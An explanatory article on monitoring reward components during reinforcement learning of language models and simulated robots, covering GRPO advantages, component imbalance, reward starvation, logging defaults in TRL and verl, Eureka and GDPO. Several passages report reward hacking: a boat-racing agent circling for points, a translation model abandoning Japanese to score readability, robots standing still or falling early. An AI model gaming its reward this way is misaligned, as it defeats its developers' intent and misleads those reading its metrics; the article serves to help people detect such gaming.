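# Monitoring rewards during reinforcement learning: component imbalance, reward starvation and entropy collapse

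## What a training run optimises and what its logs show

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers have long used it to make simulated robots walk. AI companies now use it on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, after those models have learned to predict text.

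The score usually has several parts. A developer who wants answers that are correct, short and neatly laid out scores each quality separately and adds the scores, and the algorithm optimises only the sum. The sum can rise while one part gets worse, or long after one part has stopped affecting training. So developers record each part separately, along with some measurements of the model itself, and check them during the run.

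### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. An action is a joint movement for a robot and a token (a word or a piece of one) for a language model. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training tool, describes training as a loop of four steps. The policy first generates several rollouts for each prompt. The algorithm then scores them and compares the scores, estimates how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and combines these results into a loss, which it uses to compute the change to the model's parameters. The updated policy generates the next rollouts.

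Each separately computed part of the score is a *reward component*, and the *total reward* is normally their weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained code-writing models on a reward with seven components. Passing every test has a weight of 0.60, structural similarity to a reference solution 0.30, running without errors 0.25 and running faster than the reference 0.20. Three checks on format, syntax and compilation have a weight of 0.05 each. A program with the right structure but one wrong number can therefore receive a reward of 0.70 without solving the problem.

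A raw score does not settle whether the algorithm should encourage a rollout, since 0.70 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. The algorithm needs a baseline, and the *advantage* is how much better a rollout scored than that baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, takes the baseline from the *group*, the set of rollouts for the same prompt:

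Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean of R) / (group standard deviation of R)

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, which raises the token's probability if positive and lowers it if negative. A sound step in a low-scoring answer therefore also becomes less likely. PPO, an older method, trains a second model to predict the baseline. GRPO avoids that extra computation, but it can learn only from differences in reward within a group.

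Two devices keep the policy from changing too fast. *Clipping* looks at the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. The other device is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities π have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before the run:

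KL = Σ π(v) · log[ π(v) / π_ref(v) ]

The sum runs over every possible next token v. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. People call it a distance, although swapping the two models changes the result.

*Policy entropy* uses the policy's probabilities alone and measures how widely it spreads them:

H = −Σ π(v) · log π(v)

Training tools average this over the tokens of the rollouts. Suppose the reference model gives each of two tokens a 50% probability, and training raises the probability of one of them to 99%. Entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06, and the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.64.

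### Three faults, and reward hacking

*Component imbalance* occurs when one reward component determines most of the update, whatever weights the designer intended. This usually happens because that component varies over a much wider range than the others. The policy improves on that component while the others stagnate or decline.

*Reward starvation* is a state in which the reward, or one component of it, hardly varies between rollouts, so the model can learn little or nothing from it. It happens when tasks are too hard or have become too easy. If four rollouts of a task all fail or all succeed, they form a *zero-signal group*, in which every rollout has the same reward and every advantage is zero. *Monitoring RFT training*, Amazon's guidance for customers who run reinforcement learning on its cloud service, AWS, gives a rough threshold for tasks that are too hard. Training may struggle when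 fewer than 5% of examples earn a positive reward, and Amazon then suggests teaching the model from worked examples first.

*Entropy collapse* is a fall in policy entropy that leaves the model repeating a few high-probability answers and unable to find better ones. Some fall is normal, because a policy's next-token distribution narrows as it learns. A collapse also contributes to reward starvation, because near-identical rollouts tend to get identical scores.

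*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what the designer wanted the reward to measure. It is the hardest of these problems to spot from the reward curves, because they may all look healthy while it happens.

### Which component steers the update

The average of each reward component is a poor guide to its influence on training. GRPO subtracts the group mean, so only differences between rollouts in the same group affect the update, and larger differences affect it more. Adding 100 to every rollout's format score would raise that component's average by 100 and leave every advantage unchanged. Similarly, once every program in a group parses, the syntax check in the coding reward above has the highest average it can reach but contributes nothing to the update.

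A better measure comes from splitting up the variance of the total reward. Variance is the covariance of a quantity with itself, so Var(R) = Cov(R, R). Writing one of those two R's as the weighted sum gives Var(R) = Σ wₖ Cov(rₖ, R), and dividing through by Var(R) gives each component a share:

shareₖ = wₖ · Cov(rₖ, R) / Var(R)

The shares add up to 1. A component with a share near 1 accounts for nearly all the differences in total reward, and therefore in advantage. A negative share means the component tends to be high where the total is low, so the update favours lower values of it.

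Here is an invented group of four rollouts with two components, correctness and a length penalty, each with a weight of 1.

| Rollout | Correctness | Length penalty | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −4 | −3 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 1 | −3 | −2 | −0.45 |

The totals have a mean of −1.5 and a variance of 1.25. Correctness has a covariance of −0.5 with the total, so its share is −0.4. The length penalty has a covariance of 1.75 and a share of 1.4. Both correct answers get negative advantages, and the shortest wrong answer gets the largest positive one. This can't be seen from the component averages, 0.5 and −2. If the policy ended up producing only answers like rollout 3, the average total would improve from −1.5 to 0 while correctness fell to 0.

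The length penalty had more influence than correctness despite their equal weights, because it varies about three times as widely. Cutting its weight to 0.1 happens to swap the shares exactly, to 1.4 for correctness and −0.4 for length, and gives both correct answers positive advantages. Small differences in the formula matter much less. For example, verl, an open-source training library from ByteDance, divides by n − 1 instead of n when it computes the standard deviation. This would change the advantages of −1.34 and −0.45 to −1.16 and −0.39, without changing the signs or the shares.

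*GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct rollout can receive a negative advantage once other components with positive weights enter the sum. Hu and colleagues give an example of a group with three rewards. Two are almost perfectly correlated (0.98), while the third is nearly unrelated to either but varies on a far larger scale. The third reward's variance alone makes up 91% of the variance of the total. Adding its covariances with the other two raises its share to about 93%, leaving about 3% for each of them.

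*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlation between a reward component and the GRPO advantage, and concludes that GRPO favours the components with the highest variance. Multiplying this correlation by the ratio of the component's standard deviation to the total's gives the component's share of the total's variance. The conclusion is safest when the components are unrelated, because a component with little variance can still correlate well with the advantage if it moves together with a dominant one. High variance may also be noise. In one of the paper's simulations, a policy chose among 50 actions and received three rewards, all based on the same underlying value of each action, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO followed the noisiest reward and learned the two cleaner ones slowly or not at all.

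Their translation experiment shows the same thing in language models trained to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for how easy the Japanese is to read. A small Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 on test data while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, so the sum of the two went up. Part of the gain was fake, because the model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One output was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's in only 35.6% of comparisons. Two other models trained in the same way also lost some accuracy, but the judge preferred their translations to those of their untrained versions in 66% and 53% of comparisons.

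A component's share describes the advantages in a group, but the parameter update also depends on clipping, any KL penalty and the length of the rollouts. The share has to be computed within each group, because figures for a whole batch also reflect differences in difficulty between prompts. When two components nearly cancel, the variance of the total is tiny and the shares become very large, so the median over groups is a steadier summary than the mean.

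### What to record

The table lists the measurements worth keeping. "Raw" means before any weighting or rescaling.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each raw component | Which qualities are rising, flat or falling | How much each one steers the update |
| Spread of each raw component within groups | Whether the component still separates one rollout from another | Whether it pulls with the other components or against them |
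| Covariance share of each component | Which component sets the advantages | Whether that component measures the right thing |
| Fraction of zero-signal groups | How much of the batch teaches nothing | Whether those groups are all right or all wrong |
| Policy entropy | Whether the policy is narrowing or spreading its choices | Whether it is narrowing onto good answers |
| KL from the reference model | How far the policy has moved | Whether the move was an improvement |
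| Response length and share cut off at the limit | Padding, excessive brevity, a limit that is too tight | Whether the task needs longer answers |
| Clipping fraction | How often the update runs into its limit | Much at all, if each batch serves for a single update |
| Held-out evaluation | Whether gains extend to tasks or measures outside the reward | Which component is at fault |
| Sampled transcripts | What the policy is doing to earn its score | How common a behaviour is, if the sample is small |

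Loss and average total reward usually sit at the top of a dashboard, but both can mislead. A GRPO loss can fall because the rollouts have all become equally mediocre, and it can rise while the policy improves, as von Csefalvay (2026) explains in *The post-training instrument cluster*. Amazon lists average total reward first and expects it to go up. Von Csefalvay's claim that "reward alone tells you nothing" is close to the truth when the reward sums several components, but too strong when the reward is a single right-or-wrong check, because its average is then the model's accuracy on the training prompts. Even with a single check, an average at the maximum is a reason to stop. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a summary of a chapter in Sebastian Raschka's textbook on reasoning models, notes that the training signal is gone once every rollout is correct.

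The same summary recommends tracking the standard deviation of the advantages and treating a value near zero as a sign that learning has stopped. This works, but the measure is coarse. GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards, so every group whose rewards vary ends up with advantages of the same overall size, and the batch-wide figure reflects only how many such groups remain. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for diffusion models (the kind behind many image generators), recommends plotting the average spread of the rewards themselves, which typically declines before the fraction of zero-signal groups jumps. It treats a fraction that stays above about 0.5 as a sign that the reward has saturated or that the tasks are badly matched to the model.

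When the reward has several components, the zero-signal fraction can miss a component that is flat, meaning that every answer in the group gets the same score on it. For example, four wrong answers with length penalties of 0, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03 have different total rewards, so the group does not count as zero-signal even though correctness provides no learning signal. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation scales the differences up to advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same size as in the earlier example, so the whole update for that prompt is based on length. Counting flat groups separately for each component catches this.

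When rewards stop varying, the KL penalty becomes the main influence on the parameter updates. According to the Manning summary, it can then contribute to a collapse instead of preventing one.

Length is worth monitoring partly because generation limits can distort rewards. A program cut off halfway may not compile and so score zero, and von Csefalvay notes that the policy can learn to favour shorter outputs as a result. Comparing the rewards of cut-off and finished rollouts will show whether this distortion is occurring. Amazon also advises tracking how often the reward function itself fails, through timeouts or badly formatted results. If a failed call returns zero, its score is indistinguishable from that of a wrong answer.

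Held-out evaluation and transcripts are the main defence against reward hacking, because they do not depend on the reward. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run where the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When this happens, Verma advises checking the separate reward components first and then auditing the model's behaviour. Held-out scores can also mislead if the test is small. In one of Verma's comparisons, the ranking from 36 samples changed when the test grew to 500.

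### What two libraries log by default

Most developers see whatever their training library logs. verl and Hugging Face's TRL are two common ones. The details for verl come from its Chinese-language guide to settings and metrics, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, dated July 2026.

| Measurement | TRL's GRPO trainer | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Mean and standard deviation | Mean, maximum and minimum |
| Each component | Mean and standard deviation | Only with one particular estimator, GDPO |
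| Covariance share | No | No |
| Fraction of zero-signal groups | Yes | No |
| Policy entropy | Yes | Off |
| KL from the reference model | Off | Off |
| Response length and cut-off share | Yes | Yes |
| Clipping fraction | Yes | Yes |
| Held-out evaluation | Off | Before training only |
| Transcripts | Off | Off |

TRL logs more than verl, which matters for a run with several reward components. With verl's default metrics, a developer sees one reward curve, which would not easily reveal imbalance or starvation. The exception is when the developer selects GDPO, which rescales each component to the same spread before adding them up; verl then logs the components too. Neither library computes the covariance share, which requires the component scores of individual rollouts. Both run regular held-out tests and save transcripts only if the developer switches these on, so a run on default settings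 lacks the two records most likely to expose reward hacking.

TRL sets the KL coefficient to zero by default, and it logs the KL divergence only when the coefficient is nonzero. Some of the figures it does log are easy to misread. TRL makes one update per batch by default, so the new and old probabilities are the same at the moment of the update and nothing is clipped. With this setting, a clipping fraction of zero doesn't indicate whether the run is stable. TRL's `completions/clipped_ratio` is the share of answers cut off at the length limit and is unrelated to this kind of clipping.

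The metric `reward_std` has changed meaning. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defined it as the average standard deviation within groups, while the current version defines it as the standard deviation over the full batch. Von Csefalvay calls the within-group spread the single most important GRPO metric and recommends using `reward_std` to read it, which works only under the old definition. If half the prompts in a batch get only correct answers and the other half only wrong ones, every group is zero-signal, but the batch-wide standard deviation is 0.5, the maximum for rewards of 0 and 1. A developer relying on the old definition would see a strong learning signal where there is none. `frac_reward_zero_std`, TRL's name for the fraction of zero-signal groups, would be 1.

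verl has a trap of its own. GRPO is not its default method, and its default number of rollouts per prompt is one. A developer who selects GRPO and forgets to raise that number gets groups of one, for which verl's code sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The advantage is then just the raw reward, with no comparison behind it, and with rewards of 0 and 1 no wrong answer ever gets a negative advantage.

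## Simulated robots: logging each term of the reward

Roboticists have long trained robots using rewards with many components, which they call *terms*. *Shape Your Body* (2026) uses 23 terms to teach simulated robots to walk. Predicting how that many terms will interact is hard, so robot-training tools commonly keep a running total for each one.

### What a robot earns by standing still

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a dog-sized robot with four legs, at the same time. On flat ground it learned to walk in under four minutes. Each copy receives a command, consisting of a velocity and a turning rate, and a reward with nine terms. The main term pays for matching the commanded velocity v*:

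speed reward = exp(−|v* − v|² / 0.25)

This equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded and approaches 0 as the error grows. A second term of the same form, with half the weight, rewards matching the commanded turning rate. Six penalties cover bouncing, tilting, joint motion, motor torque (a rough stand-in for energy use), abrupt changes in the joint targets, and collisions. The ninth term rewards long steps. Falling has no separate penalty, but the episode ends if the robot's body hits the ground, so the robot loses any reward it would have received in the remaining time.

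Each weight is multiplied by the length of a time step, so the weights can be read as points per second. The two matching terms can add at most 1.5 points a second, or 30 over a full 20-second episode. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still gets only 0.02 points a second for speed but the full 0.5 for turning, because it is correctly not turning. If the commanded speed is 0.5 metres per second, standing still earns 0.87 points a second from these two terms, more than half the maximum. Walking perfectly would add 0.63, so standing still scores higher if walking brings more than that in extra penalties.

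Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe this failure in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. Low penalties on torque and joint speed produce unnatural movement, while high ones produce a robot that stands still. They call standing a good local minimum, meaning that small departures from it, such as a clumsy first step, make the score worse. Their policy also starts there, because it sets target positions for the joints and keeps the robot standing even before training. They solved the problem by starting the penalties at 30% of their full weight and raising them during training.

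A robot can also limit its losses by ending the episode early. If it loses points every second, a quick fall scores better than staying upright. The invented log below shows both failures when the penalties are too heavy. The command is 1 metre per second straight ahead, and the rewards are totals for one episode.

| Behaviour | Speed reward | Turning reward | Penalties | Total | Episode length |
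|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks well | 18.0 | 9.5 | −24.0 | 3.5 | 20 s |
| Stands still | 0.4 | 10.0 | −1.0 | 9.4 | 20 s |
| Flails without falling | 2.0 | 6.0 | −38.0 | −30.0 | 20 s |
| Flails and falls | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 | 1 s |

If training takes the robot from flailing to standing still, the total reward rises from −30 to 9.4. Nearly all of the gain comes from smaller penalties, while the speed reward stays at the bottom of its range. This is visible when the terms are logged separately, but the total alone looks like success.

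Early falls are easier to misread. The penalties shrink from −38 to −1.9 because the episode is 20 times shorter, but they might shrink the same way if the robot had learned to move smoothly. The penalty per second hasn't changed. So the log needs to include episode length, and preferably the reason each episode ended. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a paper on a current robot simulator, lists reward contributions and termination causes among the things users can log term by term.

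### Fixes that create new blind spots

One remedy for early falls is a penalty for ending the episode, which *MPC-Injection* (2026) gives a weight of −10. The effect of this weight depends on the simulator. According to mujocolab's documentation for its simulator mjlab, the software by default multiplies every term by the length of a time step, so that totals don't depend on the number of steps per second. Because a fall happens in a single step, a weight of −10 at 50 steps a second would subtract only 0.2 points, which would be clear from a log of the episode total.

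Another remedy is to keep the reward from going negative. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) uses a reward that cannot fall below zero, which encourages the policy to survive longer. *Shape Your Body* replaces a negative sum with zero before adding a bonus for staying alive. LeggedGym-Ex, another training tool, turns on a positive-rewards-only option by default in its settings page, *legged robot config*. However, terrible and merely bad movement can then both score zero, which is a form of reward starvation. The logged terms also stop adding up to the reward the policy receives, so the developer needs to record the sum before and after negative values are replaced with zero.

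Some failures don't show up in episode totals. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot had to reach a target by the end of an episode and received penalties along the way, which were larger while it walked. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run. The totals would show a completed task and modest penalties. The timing is visible only in a video or a plot of the reward within the episode.

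Defaults and bugs in logging code can leave reward logs incomplete or out of date. PyTorch's *RewardSum* can add up several named rewards separately, but it tracks only the one called "reward" unless the developer lists the others. A user on GitHub reports that one training program repeats old values in its averages when no robot has finished an episode since the last update, so a flat line could mean there is no new data.

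### Asking whether the agent favours one component

PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL*, a checklist for users of its TorchRL library, recommends checking whether the agent favours one reward component, and gives the example of speed against the size of the robot's actions. It explains that one component may be easier to optimise than the others. This cause differs from the wide variation discussed earlier, though the two can occur together. A four-legged robot can reduce its torque penalty by relaxing its motors, but it has to coordinate its legs to earn the speed reward.

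The guide suggests tracking statistics for each component, adjusting the weights, letting secondary components fade over time, or multiplying components instead of adding them. Multiplication would prevent a motionless robot from earning much from its turning reward, because a speed score of 0.02 would scale down the other components. It would also make early learning harder, since improvements in the other components barely raise the total until the robot starts moving. The guide also recommends keeping rewards between −1 and 1 and watching the agent, because an exploit may not show up in the learning curves.

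### The boat that never finished the race

The best-known exploit of this kind appears in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), where Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People understand the aim as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used those points as the reward, assuming they would reflect racing skill.

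The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by completing the course normally. This agent had found a better way to earn the reward it was given, whereas the robot that stands still is stuck on a mediocre strategy.

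Splitting that reward into components would not have helped much, since all the points came from targets and the curve would have climbed anyway. Measures outside the reward, such as the share of races finished or the distance covered along the course, would have revealed the problem. A count of hits for each target would also have helped, because three targets would have accounted for nearly all the hits. DeepMind (2020) classes the case as faulty *reward shaping*, which means rewarding intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. Shaping is safe if it is *potential-based*, roughly meaning that the agent gains points for progress and loses them for going back, so a full circle earns nothing overall.

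### Eureka: a language model reads the log

Writing these rewards is mostly guesswork. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error. Eureka hands the job to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward.
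2. It writes 16 reward functions, each of which must return its components separately as well as the total.
3. PPO trains one policy with each function that runs.
4. A fixed *fitness* measure scores each policy. It might be the humanoid's forward progress or whether a cabinet door opened. It is not part of the reward that GPT-4 writes.
5. For the best function of the round, the program lists the value of every component at about ten points in training, along with the fitness and the episode length.
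6. GPT-4 reads this list and writes 16 new functions.

A search has five rounds, and the program keeps the best reward function across all five. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, or up to 400 training runs. The instructions to GPT-4 include three rules for reading the log. If success stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward. If a component hardly changes, it should rescale, rewrite or drop that component. If one component is much larger than the others, it should rescale it.

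The tests compared Eureka's rewards with ones written by the researchers who had designed the tasks, across 29 simulated tasks and ten kinds of robot. Nine were standard tasks such as running, flying a quadcopter and turning an object in one hand, and the other 20 required two robotic hands. Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human ones on all nine standard tasks and on 15 of the two-handed ones. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the total, which is the figure the paper's summary gives for outperforming experts, so the summary appears to count any ties as wins. The average improvement was 52%, after limiting the influence of extreme scores. The training settings favoured the human rewards, because researchers had tuned them for those rewards.

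Ma and colleagues tested whether the component log mattered by giving GPT-4 only the fitness scores. Its average result on the nine standard tasks fell by 28.6%, with larger losses on the more complex robots. This is good evidence that the detailed log helps, although the test also removed the episode lengths.

The published examples also show GPT-4 making mistakes. In one, a robotic hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The reward for rotation stayed between 0.30 and 0.34 from the second checkpoint onwards, while the average number of successes rose from 0.83 to 8.83. Under Eureka's rule, a component this flat counts as one that training cannot optimise. More likely, it stayed flat because the simulator sets a new target after each success, which makes the error large again. GPT-4 sensibly kept the component and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but it got the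 formula the wrong way round. The penalty shrinks as the speed rises above the limit of 5, from 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 to almost zero at 6. In a component log, it would be close to zero both for an object that turns slowly and for one that spins wildly. The score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, possibly by chance, since each function gets only one training run during the search.

In another example, a running humanoid's speed component rose from 1 to 204 while its posture component stayed near 3.27. GPT-4 wrote that posture had little effect and that it would rebalance the two. Its new formula reduced the value of an extra 10 centimetres of height from about 0.34 points to 0.01, so posture counted for even less in absolute terms. But the formula cut the speed component far more and added a penalty for energy use. The fitness score improved from 3.79 to 4.37, but the experiment doesn't show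 which change was responsible.

### Successors and the carry-over to language models

Later systems change what the language model sees or how much training it needs. *RDA* (2026) points out that Eureka works only from numerical statistics. *RDA* also has a model examine the robot's visible behaviour to find where the robot fails and which parts of the task it completes. That could catch the last-minute dash described above. For comparison, *RDA* ran its own version of Eureka with GPT-5 and instructed it to scale every reward component to between 0 and 1 before applying weights, so that differences in units don't decide the outcome.

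The other concern is compute. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) limits its Eureka-style search to two rounds of two candidates, and the language model chooses between them without a fixed selection rule. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) uses no training runs. Its coding agent makes a change after every attempt, which takes much less compute but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

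Neither change removes Eureka's dependence on its fitness measure. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls it a serious limitation that Eureka cannot define good performance for itself. This is often manageable in simulation, because the simulator can measure exactly how far a robot ran or whether a door opened. The search then discards a bad rewrite after one wasted training run. But the fitness measure can leave out things people care about. Ma and colleagues trained another humanoid using written human feedback on its gait, and most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it, although it ran a little slower.

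Language models have an equivalent measure for some tasks, such as maths problems with known answers and programs with tests. Developers usually include those checks in the reward, so they need held-out problems to measure performance independently. For qualities such as tone or helpfulness, the only measure may be the judgement of people or another model, which can miss the same flaws as the reward.

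The logging habits carry over more easily to language models. Developers need a chatbot's response length to interpret its penalties, just as they need a robot's episode length, because a shorter answer has less room for anything penalised. They can't experiment as freely, though. One Eureka search involves up to 80 training runs and took less than a day on eight graphics processors. Few developers could train a large language model 80 times to compare rewards, so most have to diagnose problems from a handful of runs, often while one is still in progress.

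## A tool-calling model: how normalisation decides which reward counts

Language models can use other software, such as a calendar or a search engine, by writing a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. A useful call needs the right content and a layout that the software can read. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained small models with a reward for each. The format reward is 1 if every required part of the response appears in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3, depending on how many tool names, parameter names and parameter values match a reference answer.

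The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so adding them directly risks component imbalance. A common remedy is *per-component normalisation*, which rescales the components to the same spread before adding them. GDPO is one version of this method.

### Two rollouts and two rewards

Liu and colleagues start with a group of two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1, so a rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the first rollout earns nothing. If the second earns one reward, the totals are (0, 1), and if it earns both, they are (0, 2). GRPO produces advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. Passing both checks therefore counts for no more than passing one. (These figures use the n − 1 version of the standard deviation. The other version gives −1 and 1.)

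GDPO normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ)

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

| Totals | Rewards that differ between the rollouts | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages before the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | One | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (0, 2) | Both | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| (1, 2) | One | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

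Under GDPO, only (0, 2) gets different advantages. The other two pairs still get the same advantages as each other, which is reasonable because in each, one rollout passes exactly one more check than the other.

The last step normalises again, this time over the whole training batch:

Â = (A − batch mean of A) / (batch standard deviation of A + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. This step keeps advantages from growing with every reward the developer adds. It divides the whole batch by the same number, so (0, 2) keeps its larger advantages. Some of NVIDIA's runs without this step failed to converge.

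A simpler way to separate (0, 1) from (0, 2) is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues also tested this, training two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5 for 100 steps on 4,000 tool-calling examples, with four rollouts per prompt. The results are averages over five runs on a public tool-calling benchmark.

| Model size | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
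|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3 billion | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures, by 2.6 and 4.3 points for the smaller model and by less for the larger one. Dropping GRPO's division badly hurt format, even though the correctness reward rose about as much as it did with GDPO. Liu and colleagues suspect instability, but there may be a more specific reason. When all four rollouts are equally correct, only format varies, and the division scales that small difference up to full-sized advantages. Without it, such a group counts for far less than one where correctness differs by several points, so training puts little pressure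 on the model to learn the format.

### A maths run that went wrong after 400 steps

In NVIDIA's maths experiment, both rewards have the same range. An answer earns 1 for being correct and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem.

The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, learned the length rule first under both methods. Its length reward was close to the maximum within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward fell. The correctness reward then recovered, and it recovered further with GDPO than with GRPO. After about 400 steps, it began to fall again in the GRPO run. At around the same time, the longest response in each batch grew sharply, although the average length reward stayed near its maximum. A developer who logged only the average of each reward would have missed this growth.

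On AIME, a difficult American school competition, this model scored 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO shortened its answers without losing much accuracy. The share of AIME answers over the limit fell from 91.5% to 6.5%. The two larger models lost AIME accuracy under both methods, though less with GDPO.

Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO had higher accuracy than GRPO in ten of the 15 comparisons, lower accuracy in four and the same in one. These accuracy results are weaker than the paper's claim that GDPO consistently wins. GDPO produced fewer over-long answers in all 15 comparisons.

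An invented example suggests why. In a group of 16 answers, eight are correct. One correct answer is too long, and the other 15 answers are short enough. The table gives the advantages before GDPO's batch-wise step, using the standard deviation that divides by n. The last two columns use a *gated reward*, which here rewards an answer for being short enough only if it is also correct.

| Answer | Number | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
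|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 7 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −0.88 | −2.87 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Wrong but short | 8 | −0.88 | −0.74 | −0.97 | −1.88 |

With plain rewards, GRPO treats the long correct answer the same as a short wrong one, because each has a total of 1. GDPO distinguishes them, but it penalises the correct answer almost four times as heavily, because breaking the length rule is rare in this group and normalisation turns a rare failure into a large negative score. That would explain why the GDPO models so seldom went over the limit. A developer who cares most about correctness would not want the correct answer to be penalised more.

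### Changing the weight or changing the reward

To put correctness first, Liu and colleagues either lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, or gated it, as in the last two columns above. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, averaged over the five maths benchmarks. Before training, its accuracy was 68.0% and 54.2% of its answers were too long.

| Length reward | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
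|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| Plain | 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| Gated | 1 | 68.3% | 10.7% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| Gated | 0.25 | 70.6% | 20.2% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed little, and even a weight of 0.25 raised accuracy by only half a point. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model tends to maximise an easy reward unless its weight is small enough to make up for the difference in difficulty. Gating changed the behaviour much more. The early drop in correctness became slight, and each reduction in the weight now produced more long answers.

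The gated reward helped GDPO at full weight, but helped GRPO only when the weight was also lowered. GRPO with a gated reward and a weight of 0.25 was more accurate than GDPO with a plain length reward at any weight, although it also produced many more long answers. The design of the reward therefore mattered at least as much here as the normalisation.

In the coding experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a reward for the share of tests its programs passed and a gated length reward, then repeated the training with a third reward for running without errors. With two rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With three, the difference was between −0.3 and 0.7 points, but GDPO gave shorter answers with fewer bugs.

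Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on all four benchmarks, by up to 3.3 points, while GRPO's pass rate rose on three. Dilution may have caused GDPO's decline. If all the components vary and are unrelated, normalisation gives each equal influence, so adding a third component reduces the influence of the tests from a half to a third. A developer who adds a minor check to a normalised reward should therefore give that check a lower weight.

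### Lost distinctions and dominant components

GDPO's two-rollout example concerns different combinations of rewards that end up with the same advantage. This is separate from one component drowning out the others, and it can happen when all the components have the same range. Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AeSlides*, draw the distinction and analyse the second problem. They rewrite the GRPO advantage as

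A = (σ₁/σ_R)z₁ + (σ₂/σ_R)z₂ + …

where zₖ is component k after normalisation, σₖ is its standard deviation in the group and σ_R is that of the total. GRPO thus gives each normalised component an influence proportional to its spread. In simulations with four components and groups of eight, Pan and colleagues found that a component dominates once its spread is roughly three times that of the others. That fits a simple calculation. If the components are unrelated, the wide one accounts for 9/(9 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 75%, of the variance of the total.

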